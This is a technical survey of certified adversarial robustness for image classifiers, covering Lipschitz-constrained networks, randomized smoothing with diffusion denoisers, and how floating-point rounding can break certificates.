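*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a trained network is NP-hard. An upper bound is easy to compute and still gives a valid certificate, though with a smaller radius. If one layer stretches distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁L₂. The constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and the constant of a ReLU is 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound for the whole network.

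This bound can be very loose. The tiny network in the previous section had hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.5), and a logit difference of 0.6 − h₁ + 2h₂. Its layers have Lipschitz constants √2 and √5, whose product is 3.16, so the certified radius at x = 0 is 0.6/3.16 ≈ 0.19. The logit difference never changes faster than x does, so its true constant is 1, which gives a radius of 0.6. Even that is an underestimate, because the network assigns the same label to every x.

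Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated where the slack in the bound arises for a small network with ordinary training. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants was about 40 times the largest slope they could find anywhere. Replacing that largest slope with local slopes would have gained only another 13%. This suggests that the slack came mainly from multiplying the layers' constants, rather than from using one constant for all inputs.

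Designers therefore build networks for which the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is close to the network's true constant. Dividing a layer's weights by their largest singular value makes the layer 1-Lipschitz, and a chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is also 1-Lipschitz. But the layer then shrinks vectors in directions with smaller singular values. A vector that every layer multiplies by 0.9 keeps only 4% of its length after 30 layers, so it can contribute little to the margin. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve the length of every vector.

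Early designs added a penalty to the training loss for weights that were not orthogonal, which brings them close to orthogonality but does not guarantee it. Most later ones compute each orthogonal matrix from a matrix that training can adjust freely. BRONet, the network that Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, introduced, uses

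W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and V is the adjustable one. This W reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest alone. If V is the single column (1, 1), for instance, W turns (a, b) into (−b, −a), which has the same length. Some earlier methods approach orthogonality through repeated approximation, and an approximation that stops too early can break the bound on which the certificate depends.

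In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) start with orthogonal weights and multiply them by another orthogonal matrix at each training step. They approximate this matrix with a few terms of a series to save time. After each pass through the data, they replace the weights with the nearest orthogonal ones.

LipNeXt also replaces convolutions, the layers that combine neighbouring pixels. The LipNeXt paper proves that if the image wraps round at its edges, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its internal features by one pixel and mixes them with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

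The nonlinear step can be a ReLU, which never increases the distance between two inputs but erases differences between negative values. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead sort their values within pairs, which preserves the length of the vector. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of its features and leaves the others unchanged.

### Training for margin

A known Lipschitz constant does not guarantee a large certified radius. A 1-Lipschitz network that gives all classes nearly equal logits has valid certificates, but their radii are close to zero. An input counts towards certified accuracy at ε only if its margin is greater than √2·L·ε, so training has to produce margins above that threshold.

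Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·L·ε to every wrong class's logit before computing the loss. At (1, 1) in the running example, with ε = 0.3, the logits (5, 3, 0) become about (5, 4.87, 1.87). Class 1 still has the largest logit, so the point is certified at 0.3, but the cross-entropy rises from 0.13 to 0.65. Training can lower this loss by widening the margin or by reducing L. If ε is too large, a useless constant function minimizes the loss.

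On the small network mentioned above, this method raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. That is larger than the median change of 0.97 with which an attack had fooled the ordinary version of the network.

Fixing the Lipschitz constant L also stops the network from lowering its cross-entropy indefinitely by scaling up its logits, because the margin of a 1-Lipschitz network is at most √2 times the input's distance to the decision boundary.

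Lai and colleagues argue that such networks also have too little capacity to give every training example a large margin. An earlier loss rewarded larger margins without limit, and they found that this reward could dominate the gradient. Their loss rewards further increases less as an example's margin grows, which leaves more capacity for examples with small margins.

### A class for abstaining

Since no useful classifier can be robust at every input, the GloRo networks of Leino and colleagues abstain near their decision boundaries. They have one extra class, ⊥, whose logit is

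Z_⊥(x) = max [Z_i(x) + K_ij·ε], with the maximum over all classes i other than the predicted class j,

where K_ij is an upper bound on how fast the lead of j over i can change. If Z_j is greater than Z_⊥, then j leads every other class i by more than K_ij·ε, and no change of size up to ε can remove that lead. If Z_⊥ is at least as large, the network abstains. Every ordinary label from a GloRo network therefore has a certificate at ε.

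In the running example, K is 3.16 for classes 1 and 2 and 4.12 for classes 1 and 3. With ε = 0.5, the two candidates for Z_⊥ at (1, 1) are 3 + 1.58 = 4.58 and 0 + 2.06 = 2.06. Class 1's logit of 5 is larger than both, so the network outputs class 1. With ε = 0.7, Z_⊥ rises to 5.21 and the network abstains, because the boundary is only 0.63 away. A simpler version of the method bounds each logit separately and adds the constants for classes 1 and 2, which are 4.12 and 2.24. This gives Z_⊥ = 6.18 at ε = 0.5, so the network would abstain unnecessarily.

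The network always abstains within ε of a boundary, so regions with different labels are more than 2ε apart. Global robustness at ε, as defined earlier, only requires them to be more than ε apart, so a network built with ε/2 satisfies it.

An attacker can still do harm by making the network abstain. A certified input may lie just outside the abstaining region, and a small change can move it inside. Ruling this out for changes up to ε requires the predicted class j to lead every other class i by more than 2K_ij·ε at the original input.

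A network that always abstained would be globally robust, so training has to discourage abstention. Leino and colleagues treat ⊥ as a class that is never correct and apply ordinary cross-entropy to all the outputs. The loss is low only if the network is both correct and certifiably robust at the training example. Unlike Tsuzuku and colleagues' method, this loss does not penalise the network for boundaries far from the example.

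On CIFAR-10, with an L2 radius of ε = 36/255, a GloRo network reached 77.0% ordinary accuracy and 58.4% certified accuracy. The best earlier deterministic method had certified 51.3%. The GloRo network certified the whole test set in 0.4 seconds, while one of the earlier methods took 42 minutes. Its certified accuracy was probably an underestimate of its robustness, since its accuracy under PGD was 69.2% and its global Lipschitz bound was 15.8, while the largest slope found was 11.0. Using 11.0 as the constant would have raised certified accuracy to 64%. Researchers later found exploitable flaws in the reference code.

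The same inequality can help detect attacks. If a change of at most ε turns a correct label into a wrong one, the wrong class can lead by at most √2·L·ε at the changed input. Rejecting every input with a margin no larger than this catches all such attacks. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried this on ordinary networks. The global bounds on L for these networks are too large to be useful, so they estimated L near each input. On a CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every adversarial example tested within the limit, with a formal guarantee for 62% to 82% of them. But at ε = 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%.

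### Why standard attention has no global constant

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, use self-attention, which takes an input as a sequence of vectors and replaces each vector with a weighted average of them all. The weights come from a softmax of the vectors' dot products with one another, so changing a vector also changes the weights. Kim and colleagues proved that, as a result, there is no limit to how fast the output can change with the input.

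A sequence of three numbers, t, s and −s, is enough to show the problem. The weights for the first position are the softmax of t², ts and −ts. At t = 0, each weight is one third and the weighted average of the sequence is 0. A small increase in t shifts weight from −s to s, and the average grows at a rate of (1 + 2s²)/3. This rate is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, and it increases without limit as s grows, so no single Lipschitz constant L holds for every s.

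Limiting input size gives a finite constant, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the bound grows with input size and sequence length. Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the products with squared distances. This gives a global constant if the weights are suitably restricted, although their L2 bound also grows with sequence length. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves that a form of attention is 1-Lipschitz if all its input vectors have unit norm, but not otherwise.

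Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified in this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Hu and colleagues left attention out of LipNeXt for the same reason. Averaging a classifier's outputs over random noise also gives a Lipschitz bound for any architecture, including transformers.

### Certified accuracy of LipNeXt and its rivals

The table compares networks trained without extra images. AOL and SLL are earlier 1-Lipschitz designs. The radii are L2 distances of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. A change of 36/255 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image shifts each value by about two thirds of one brightness level.

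| Images | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
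| TinyImageNet | BRONet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| TinyImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

LipNeXt leads at the smallest radius on all three datasets, but AOL is almost six points ahead on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255. AOL has much lower accuracy on unperturbed images, so the best choice depends on how large an attack the defender expects.

Synthetic images help considerably. With them, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three radii. BRONet, with 68 million parameters, reached 87.2% ordinary accuracy and certified accuracies of 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5%. The larger network's advantage shrinks from 5.5 percentage points in ordinary accuracy to 1.3 in certified accuracy at the largest radius.

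On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters has 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues describe this as a gain of 3 points over earlier work, but they compare it with a BRONet trained without synthetic images. A BRONet with 86 million parameters trained with synthetic images reaches 40.7%. The improvement is clearer at a radius of 1, where certified accuracy rose from 14.2% for an earlier network to 22.4%, and ordinary accuracy rose from 18.8% to 41.0%.

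The best certified accuracy here on CIFAR-10 is 55.8% at a radius of 0.42, far below the 87.28% that the leading RobustBench model achieves under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.5.

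## Certificates from class probabilities under random noise

Randomized smoothing gives certificates without restricting the network's layers. It builds a second classifier around the unchanged network, and the outputs of this second classifier provably change slowly as the input changes. Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first guarantees of this kind, using ideas from differential privacy, a theory about limiting what a computation reveals about its data. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest radius the method can guarantee.

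### Vote shares and the certified radius

Let C be any classifier, now called the base classifier. Add noise e to the input x, drawing each coordinate of e independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The vote share of class i is

p_i(x) = Pr[C(x + e) = i],

the probability that the base classifier gives the noisy input the label i. The smoothed classifier returns the class with the largest vote share. Let A be that class, with share p_A, and let p_B be the second-largest share.

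Vote shares are class probabilities and sum to 1, but they are not softmax outputs. They count only the base classifier's label for each noisy copy, regardless of its confidence. In the running example without class 3, the logits are 4x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂. At (1, 1) the softmax gives class 1 a probability of 0.881, and multiplying the logits by 10 raises this to 1 − 2×10⁻⁹. With σ = 0.5, the vote share of class 1 is 0.897 in both cases, because scaling the logits does not move the decision boundary.

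The radius formula uses the function Φ(z), the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's label stays the same for every change with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

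The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, which could be a transformer or a program that nobody can inspect.

### Why the radius is valid

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, gave a short proof based on a Lipschitz constant. For every class i, Φ⁻¹(p_i(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance. The margin argument for Lipschitz networks then applies, with Φ⁻¹(p_i) in place of the logits. Class A remains the most probable class as long as 2‖v‖/σ < Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), which is equivalent to ‖v‖ < R.

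The constant 1/σ comes from three steps:

1. Moving x in a direction u moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The vote share of class i grows at a rate of 1/σ² times the average of (e·u)·h, where e·u is the noise's component along u, and h is 1 if the copy gets the label i and 0 otherwise.
2. For a given vote share, this average is largest if class i receives exactly the copies with the highest values of e·u. Those copies fill the space beyond a flat boundary at right angles to u.
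3. With a flat boundary at distance s from x, and x on class i's side, the vote share is Φ(s/σ). Then Φ⁻¹(p_i) = s/σ, which grows by exactly 1/σ per unit moved away from the boundary. (On the other side, s is negative.) No other shape can make it grow faster.

A linear boundary is therefore the worst case. Among all base classifiers with the same vote share at x, one with a linear boundary loses votes fastest when the attacker moves x directly toward that boundary.

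Applying Φ⁻¹ matters most when the vote is nearly unanimous. The vote share itself has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.4/σ, but a certificate based on that constant cannot exceed 1.25σ. Φ⁻¹(p_A) grows without limit as p_A approaches 1, so R does too.

In the running example, the point (1, 1) is 0.632 from the boundary. With σ = 0.5 this is 1.265 standard deviations, so p_A = Φ(1.265) ≈ 0.897 and p_B ≈ 0.103. The radius is 0.25 × (1.265 + 1.265) ≈ 0.63, which is the exact distance to the boundary. With σ = 1 the vote share of class 1 drops to 0.736, but the radius is still 0.63. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any two-class linear classifier, smoothing changes none of the labels and the formula gives the true distance for any σ.

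They also proved that the radius is tight, meaning that p_A and p_B alone cannot guarantee a larger one. For any change longer than R, some base classifier has these vote shares at x but a smoothed label that changes. A particular smoothed classifier may be much more robust than R indicates. Suppose inputs are single numbers, σ = 1, and the base classifier returns class 2 between −0.6 and 0.6 and class 1 everywhere else. At 0, class 1 has 54.9% of the vote, so the certified radius is only 0.12. But class 2's share is highest at 0, so the smoothed classifier returns class 1 for every input.

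### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and pick the most common label, A.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p_low on the true vote share of A. A standard statistical method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives a bound that is too high with probability at most α, which they set to 0.001.
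4. Abstain if p_low is one half or less. Otherwise return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_low).

Step 4 computes the radius as if every other vote went to a single rival, so p_B = 1 − p_low. The formula for R then simplifies because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p). This assumption reduces the radius only a little, because in the experiments most of the remaining votes usually went to one runner-up. The second sample has to be fresh because a class that leads among 100 votes may lead partly by chance. If step 1 picks the wrong class, its true share is at most one half, and the procedure abstains except with probability α.

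If 89,700 of 100,000 votes go to class 1 in the running example, p_low is about 0.894 and the radius is 0.62, just short of the true 0.63. With 897 votes out of 1,000, the radius is 0.55.

Sampling also limits the radius when the vote is unanimous. If the true share were p, then n votes would all go to A with probability pⁿ. The lower bound is the p for which this probability equals α, so

p_low = α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993.

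Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.81, no input can receive a radius above 3.81σ, or 1.91 with σ = 0.5, even if the base classifier gives every input the same label. The limit rises very slowly with more samples. A radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

The failure probability α applies to each run of the procedure. At α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates across 10,000 images is at most ten. Lowering α reduces the certified radius relatively little. With α at one in a million, 100,000 unanimous votes still certify a radius of 3.64σ.

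Brau and colleagues regard the computation required and the only probabilistic guarantee as the two drawbacks of smoothing. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. Predicting a label without a radius needs far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it was right on 69% and abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit the abstentions, because a change slightly smaller than R may bring the two leading vote shares too close for a small sample to separate.

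### Counting votes or averaging softmax outputs

A smoothed classifier could average the base network's softmax outputs over the noise instead of counting labels. The bound of 1/σ still holds, because the proof works for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, but the radius then depends on the scale of the logits. In the two-class running example with σ = 0.5, the average softmax probability of class 1 at (1, 1) is about 0.804, which gives a radius of 0.43, compared with 0.63 from counting labels. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the average to 0.896 and the radius to almost 0.63, because nearly every softmax output is then close to 0 or 1 and averaging them is almost the same as counting labels.

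Salman and colleagues certify votes for this final guarantee but use averaged softmax outputs to attack the smoothed classifier. An attacker can estimate a gradient from votes alone, but they found that attack weak, probably because the estimate is too noisy. Their better attack maximises

−log E[F_y(x + v + e)],

the cross-entropy of the averaged probability. Cohen and colleagues had tried averaging the cross-entropy instead, E[−log F_y(x + v + e)], with little success. The order matters because a single noisy copy with a true-class probability of 10⁻²⁰ adds 46 to the sum of the losses, although it costs the true class only one vote.

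Adversarial training with the better attack raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at an L2 radius of 0.5, and from 19% to 28% at a radius of 2. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 43% to 58%, and to 63% with extra training images. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network helped noticeably less, because it optimises that network instead of the smoothed classifier being certified.

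### Removing the noise before classifying

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if that classifier can correctly classify very noisy images. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 size of about 194, roughly 100 times the largest radius it can certify. An ordinary network is not trained on such images, so Cohen and colleagues trained their network on noisy images.

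*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treats the pair as the base classifier, without retraining either network. The denoiser is a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. It learns to predict the clean image from a noisy one at every noise level. For each noisy copy, the method finds the step whose noise level matches σ, rescales the copy to suit the model, runs the model once to predict the clean image, and classifies the result.

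The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for this method and for the original one.

| Method | σ | Ordinary accuracy | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images (2019) | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on noisy images (2019) | 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on noisy images (2019) | 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |
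| Diffusion denoising (2022) | 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoising (2022) | 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoising (2022) | 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros occur because even a unanimous vote can certify a radius of at most 3.81σ with the 100,000 copies used in 2019, and 3.20σ with the 10,000 used in 2022. More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the image, so accuracy falls at small radii. At a radius of 1, the 54.3% is more than twice the 22.4% that LipNeXt certifies without sampling.

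Diffusion denoising improved on the best earlier smoothing results by 14 percentage points at a radius of 0.5 and by 10 at 1.0. It was slightly behind them at 1.5 and 2.0 and 10 points behind at 3.0, although Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues claim a lead up to 2. They suspect that under heavy noise the model adds false details, which sometimes belong to another class. The smaller sample probably also contributed to the weaker results at large radii. At σ = 1, certifying a radius of 3 allows at most three votes for other classes among 10,000 copies, but would allow about 100 among 100,000.

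The usual many-step denoising procedure for generating images made this worse. Each step adds a little fresh noise, and the final picture looks sharper but may show a different object. A procedure that adds no fresh noise worked better than a single step. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0%, but it required running the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

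Some of the gain on ImageNet may come from the classifier, which was trained on a larger set of images. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, a classifier trained with extra data reached a certified accuracy of 63.0%, compared with 55.7% for one trained without it. A little further training on denoised images raised these figures to 65.5% and 63.8%, narrowing the gap from 7.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

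### Spending the noise more carefully

Using one σ for all inputs is a compromise, since some images would still be recognisable with much more noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies σ between inputs and reports strong results at both small and large radii, which a single σ cannot provide, for a modest increase in computation. Varying σ requires care because the proof assumes the same noise at x and at x + v, but an attacker's change v could alter the choice of σ.

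A different approach is to look at the image several times. If a program takes k noisy looks with standard deviations σ₁ to σ_k, they reveal as much about the image as one look with

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k².

Two noisy views of an image at σ = 0.71, for instance, provide as much information as one at σ = 0.5. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, start a diffusion model from pure noise and give it a very noisy view of the real image at each step, until the views together provide as much information as one view at a chosen σ. The certificate is then the usual one for that σ.

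They tested 250 ImageNet photographs and measured certified accuracy at radius zero, the share that the procedure classified correctly without abstaining. At σ = 1.5 their best version scored 46.8%, compared with 38.4% for one-step denoising, but at σ = 1 one-step denoising was slightly ahead, at 62.0% to 61.2%. Much of the gain at σ = 1.5 came from letting the classifier vote five times on each noisy sample. An earlier method with many steps and the same five votes, but no guidance from the real image, reached 45.6%. With only 250 images, the 1.2-point difference between that method and their best version could easily be chance.

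### L∞ limits and high dimension

Gaussian noise gives a guarantee in L2. If an attacker may change each of d coordinates by up to ε, the L2 size of the change can reach ε√d, so an L2 radius of R certifies an L∞ radius of R/√d. No larger L∞ radius can be certified from Gaussian noise and the vote shares alone, because the attacker can change every coordinate by the full ε, and the worst-case base classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to that change.

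On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so an L∞ limit of 2/255 requires an L2 radius of 0.435. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of test images at that radius, slightly more than the 66.04% of the best interval-trained network in 2026, but they apparently used extra images. At 8/255 the required radius is 1.74, and their best certified accuracy is about 25%, well below the 40.39% of a network built to have a known Lipschitz constant in L∞. For ImageNet photographs, √d is 388, so a limit of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1. Certifying that radius with 100,000 unanimous votes requires a σ of at least 1.6. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so noise this strong hides most of the picture.

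Changing the noise distribution does not remove the factor √d. Suppose the noise has mean zero and root mean square s in each coordinate. Let v be a change whose entries are all ε or −ε, and let the base classifier apply a threshold to the dot product of v and the noisy input. Adding v to the input raises this product by ε²d. The noise's contribution to the product has mean square ε²s²d when averaged over all choices of signs in v, so for at least one choice its root mean square is at most εs√d. If s is below ε√d/4, the rise is more than four times this root mean square. By a standard inequality, a threshold halfway up the rise then gives the original label at least 80% of the votes before the change and at most 20% after it. Certifying ε from an 80% vote share therefore requires s to be at least ε√d/4 for any such noise distribution. For ImageNet at ε = 4/255, this minimum is 1.5 times the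 full range from black to white.

High dimension is less of a problem for L2. The formula for R does not contain d, and Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under more noise. Enlarging a picture from 56 to 224 pixels a side turns each pixel into 16, and averaging those 16 cuts the noise to a quarter, so the classifier can tolerate four times the σ and certify four times the radius. But the same visible change is also four times as large in L2, so the larger radius covers no greater visible change. A radius of 0.5 on a 224-pixel photograph lets an attacker who spreads the change evenly shift each pixel value by about a third of one brightness level.

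### Attempts to reduce the sampling cost

*RRISE* (2026), which proposes a surrogate to estimate the radius, describes earlier ways to reduce sampling. A program can stop when its estimate is stable, use fewer noisy copies for easy inputs, or reuse results from a related classifier. These methods all still run the network on many noisy copies of each new input.

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace most certificates with a test that takes less compute, such as checking whether the network's highest score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using unlabelled inputs, so that on average at most a chosen share of future inputs, here 5%, pass the test even though an attacker has changed their labels. On ImageNet, with an L2 radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% of images using 2,000 noisy copies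 of each. This test approved 56.11% using 51 copies, 50 of them to find the label. Running the full certificate whenever the test failed raised the share of images approved or certified to 72.35%, with an average of 829 copies per image.

The 5% is an average over inputs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues say that it need not hold for any particular input or class. An attacker who can choose the original image as well as the change could keep submitting images on which the test fails. The usual α limits the chance of a false certificate for each input, so this strategy helps the attacker much less.

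The method in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) runs the network once on the original input and estimates how noise would spread its logits. It then draws class probabilities from a simple distribution fitted to that spread, counts how often each class is the most probable, and puts these counts into the usual formula. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, this was up to 494 times as fast as ordinary smoothing.

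The method's statistical bound covers the error from drawing a finite number of samples from the fitted distribution. A certificate for the real smoothed classifier also requires that the fitted distribution not overstate the leading class's vote share. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification, but their calculation treats most of the network as linear around the input, an approximation they introduce for small noise. At σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 size of about 14, while the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 votes is 0.95.

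## What a certificate does and does not guarantee

If a prediction is certified at radius 0.5, the analysed classifier would, in exact arithmetic, give the same label to every input within 0.5 of the original in the stated norm. The certificate does not guarantee that the label is correct or that the system is safe from attack, although a user may assume either.

### Certified errors

Brau and colleagues point out that certifying a label as correct would require knowing the true class at prediction time. A user who knew the true class would not need the classifier. Even a confident but wrong prediction can therefore have a large certified radius.

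*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives the figures needed to count such errors. The radii in the table are L2 distances, and the last column is the difference between the two columns before it. Fashion MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and HIGGS is a two-class physics benchmark with 28 measurements per example.

| Data and radius | Accuracy | Certified | Certified and correct | Certified but wrong |
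|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.40% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 0.34% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 89.10% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 4.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.74% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 10.17% |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 71.91% | 82.88% | 62.69% | 20.19% |

On CIFAR-10, 22% of the certified labels were wrong, compared with 42% of all labels, so a certificate was some evidence that a label was right. On HIGGS, 24% of the certified labels and 28% of all labels were wrong, so a certificate was hardly any evidence. The HIGGS network had certificates for 72% of its errors.

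### Inputs that an attacker has already changed

A deployed classifier may receive inputs that an attacker has already changed. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which is to compute the certificate at the received input x′, use the label if it is certified at ε, and abstain otherwise. If the label is certified and the attacker moved the original input x by at most ε, then x lies within ε of x′ and the classifier gives both inputs the same label, so the attack did not change the label.

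An attacker who moves the input further can obtain a certificate for the wrong label. In the running example, the logits are 4x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂ and 0, and the point (1, 1) belongs to class 1. Moving it by 1.41 to (0, 2) changes the logits to (2, 4, 0), so the classifier assigns class 2. The new point is 0.63 from the decision boundary, so the wrong label has a valid certificate at radius 0.5.

The standard procedure also assumes that an attacker who can make a change can also make its reverse. If a spammer can only add words, recovering the original message from the received one means deleting words, so the filter needs a certificate against deletions rather than insertions.

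### The limits of the stated set and the analysed model

A certificate with an L2 radius of 0.3 on an MNIST image covers changing one pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white, or all 784 pixels by about 2.7 of the 255 brightness levels each. It does not cover turning a single black pixel white, or the larger changes that many real attackers can make.

The radius also applies at the point where the analysis starts, usually the network's input. For HIGGS, Murray measures the radius after rescaling each measurement to a standard deviation of 1, so the same radius allows changes of different sizes in the measurements' original units. If preprocessing can stretch distances by a factor of up to K, a radius of R at the network's input guarantees only R/K at the original input. For example, doubling an image's contrast before classification halves the radius. Some preprocessing steps have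 no finite K. A tiny change to a photograph may make a face detector crop a different part of it, and a certificate for the network that receives the crop then guarantees nothing about the photograph.

If a company later compresses the network by rounding its weights, the old certificates do not apply to the new network.

### How rounding reverses a comparison

Computers store most real numbers only approximately. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits, and two classes have the logits

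Z₁ = 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 and Z₂ = 1000 + 0.6.

The exact values are Z₁ = 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1000.8 and Z₂ = 1000.6, so class 1 wins. The computer, adding from left to right, rounds 1000.4 down to 1000 twice and gets Z₁ = 1000. It rounds Z₂ up to 1001, so class 2 wins. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, Z₁ also becomes 1001 and the classes tie. A proof that class 1 wins is correct for the exact sums but wrong for this program.

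Neural networks often use 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The paper distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the network computed in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs.

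Rounding can cause a false certificate in two places. The network may compute its logits inaccurately, or the certifier may compute the radius inaccurately.

### Attacks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a mixed-integer solver. A complete verifier is a good target because its answers leave no slack to absorb rounding errors. Their attack had three steps:

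1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the perturbation set with the smallest margin, which is barely above zero.
3. Make random changes of about 10⁻⁷ to that point, keeping those that lower the margin the real program computes.

They tested 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with five programs that compute the same convolutions. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified input inside a perturbation set that MIPVerify had declared safe. One program, which runs faster but makes larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

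Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found violations without darkening the images first. For a linear classifier, the certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary. They moved each image that far straight towards the boundary, then tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point values. On 45 linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, this produced violations for up to 23.24% of images. In one case, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the violating change had a computed size of 333.6087764918924.

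Most of these successes depended on rounding in the calculation of the change's size. When Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper bound on that size instead, the highest success rate fell to 0.16%, and 34 of the 45 classifiers had no violations.

Their tests on neural networks used only the rounded measurement. They found an adversarial example by taking small steps, then ran a verifier to check robustness at exactly that example's distance from the original image. β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images on a network with a single hidden unit. A mixed-integer verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images on a more ordinary small network.

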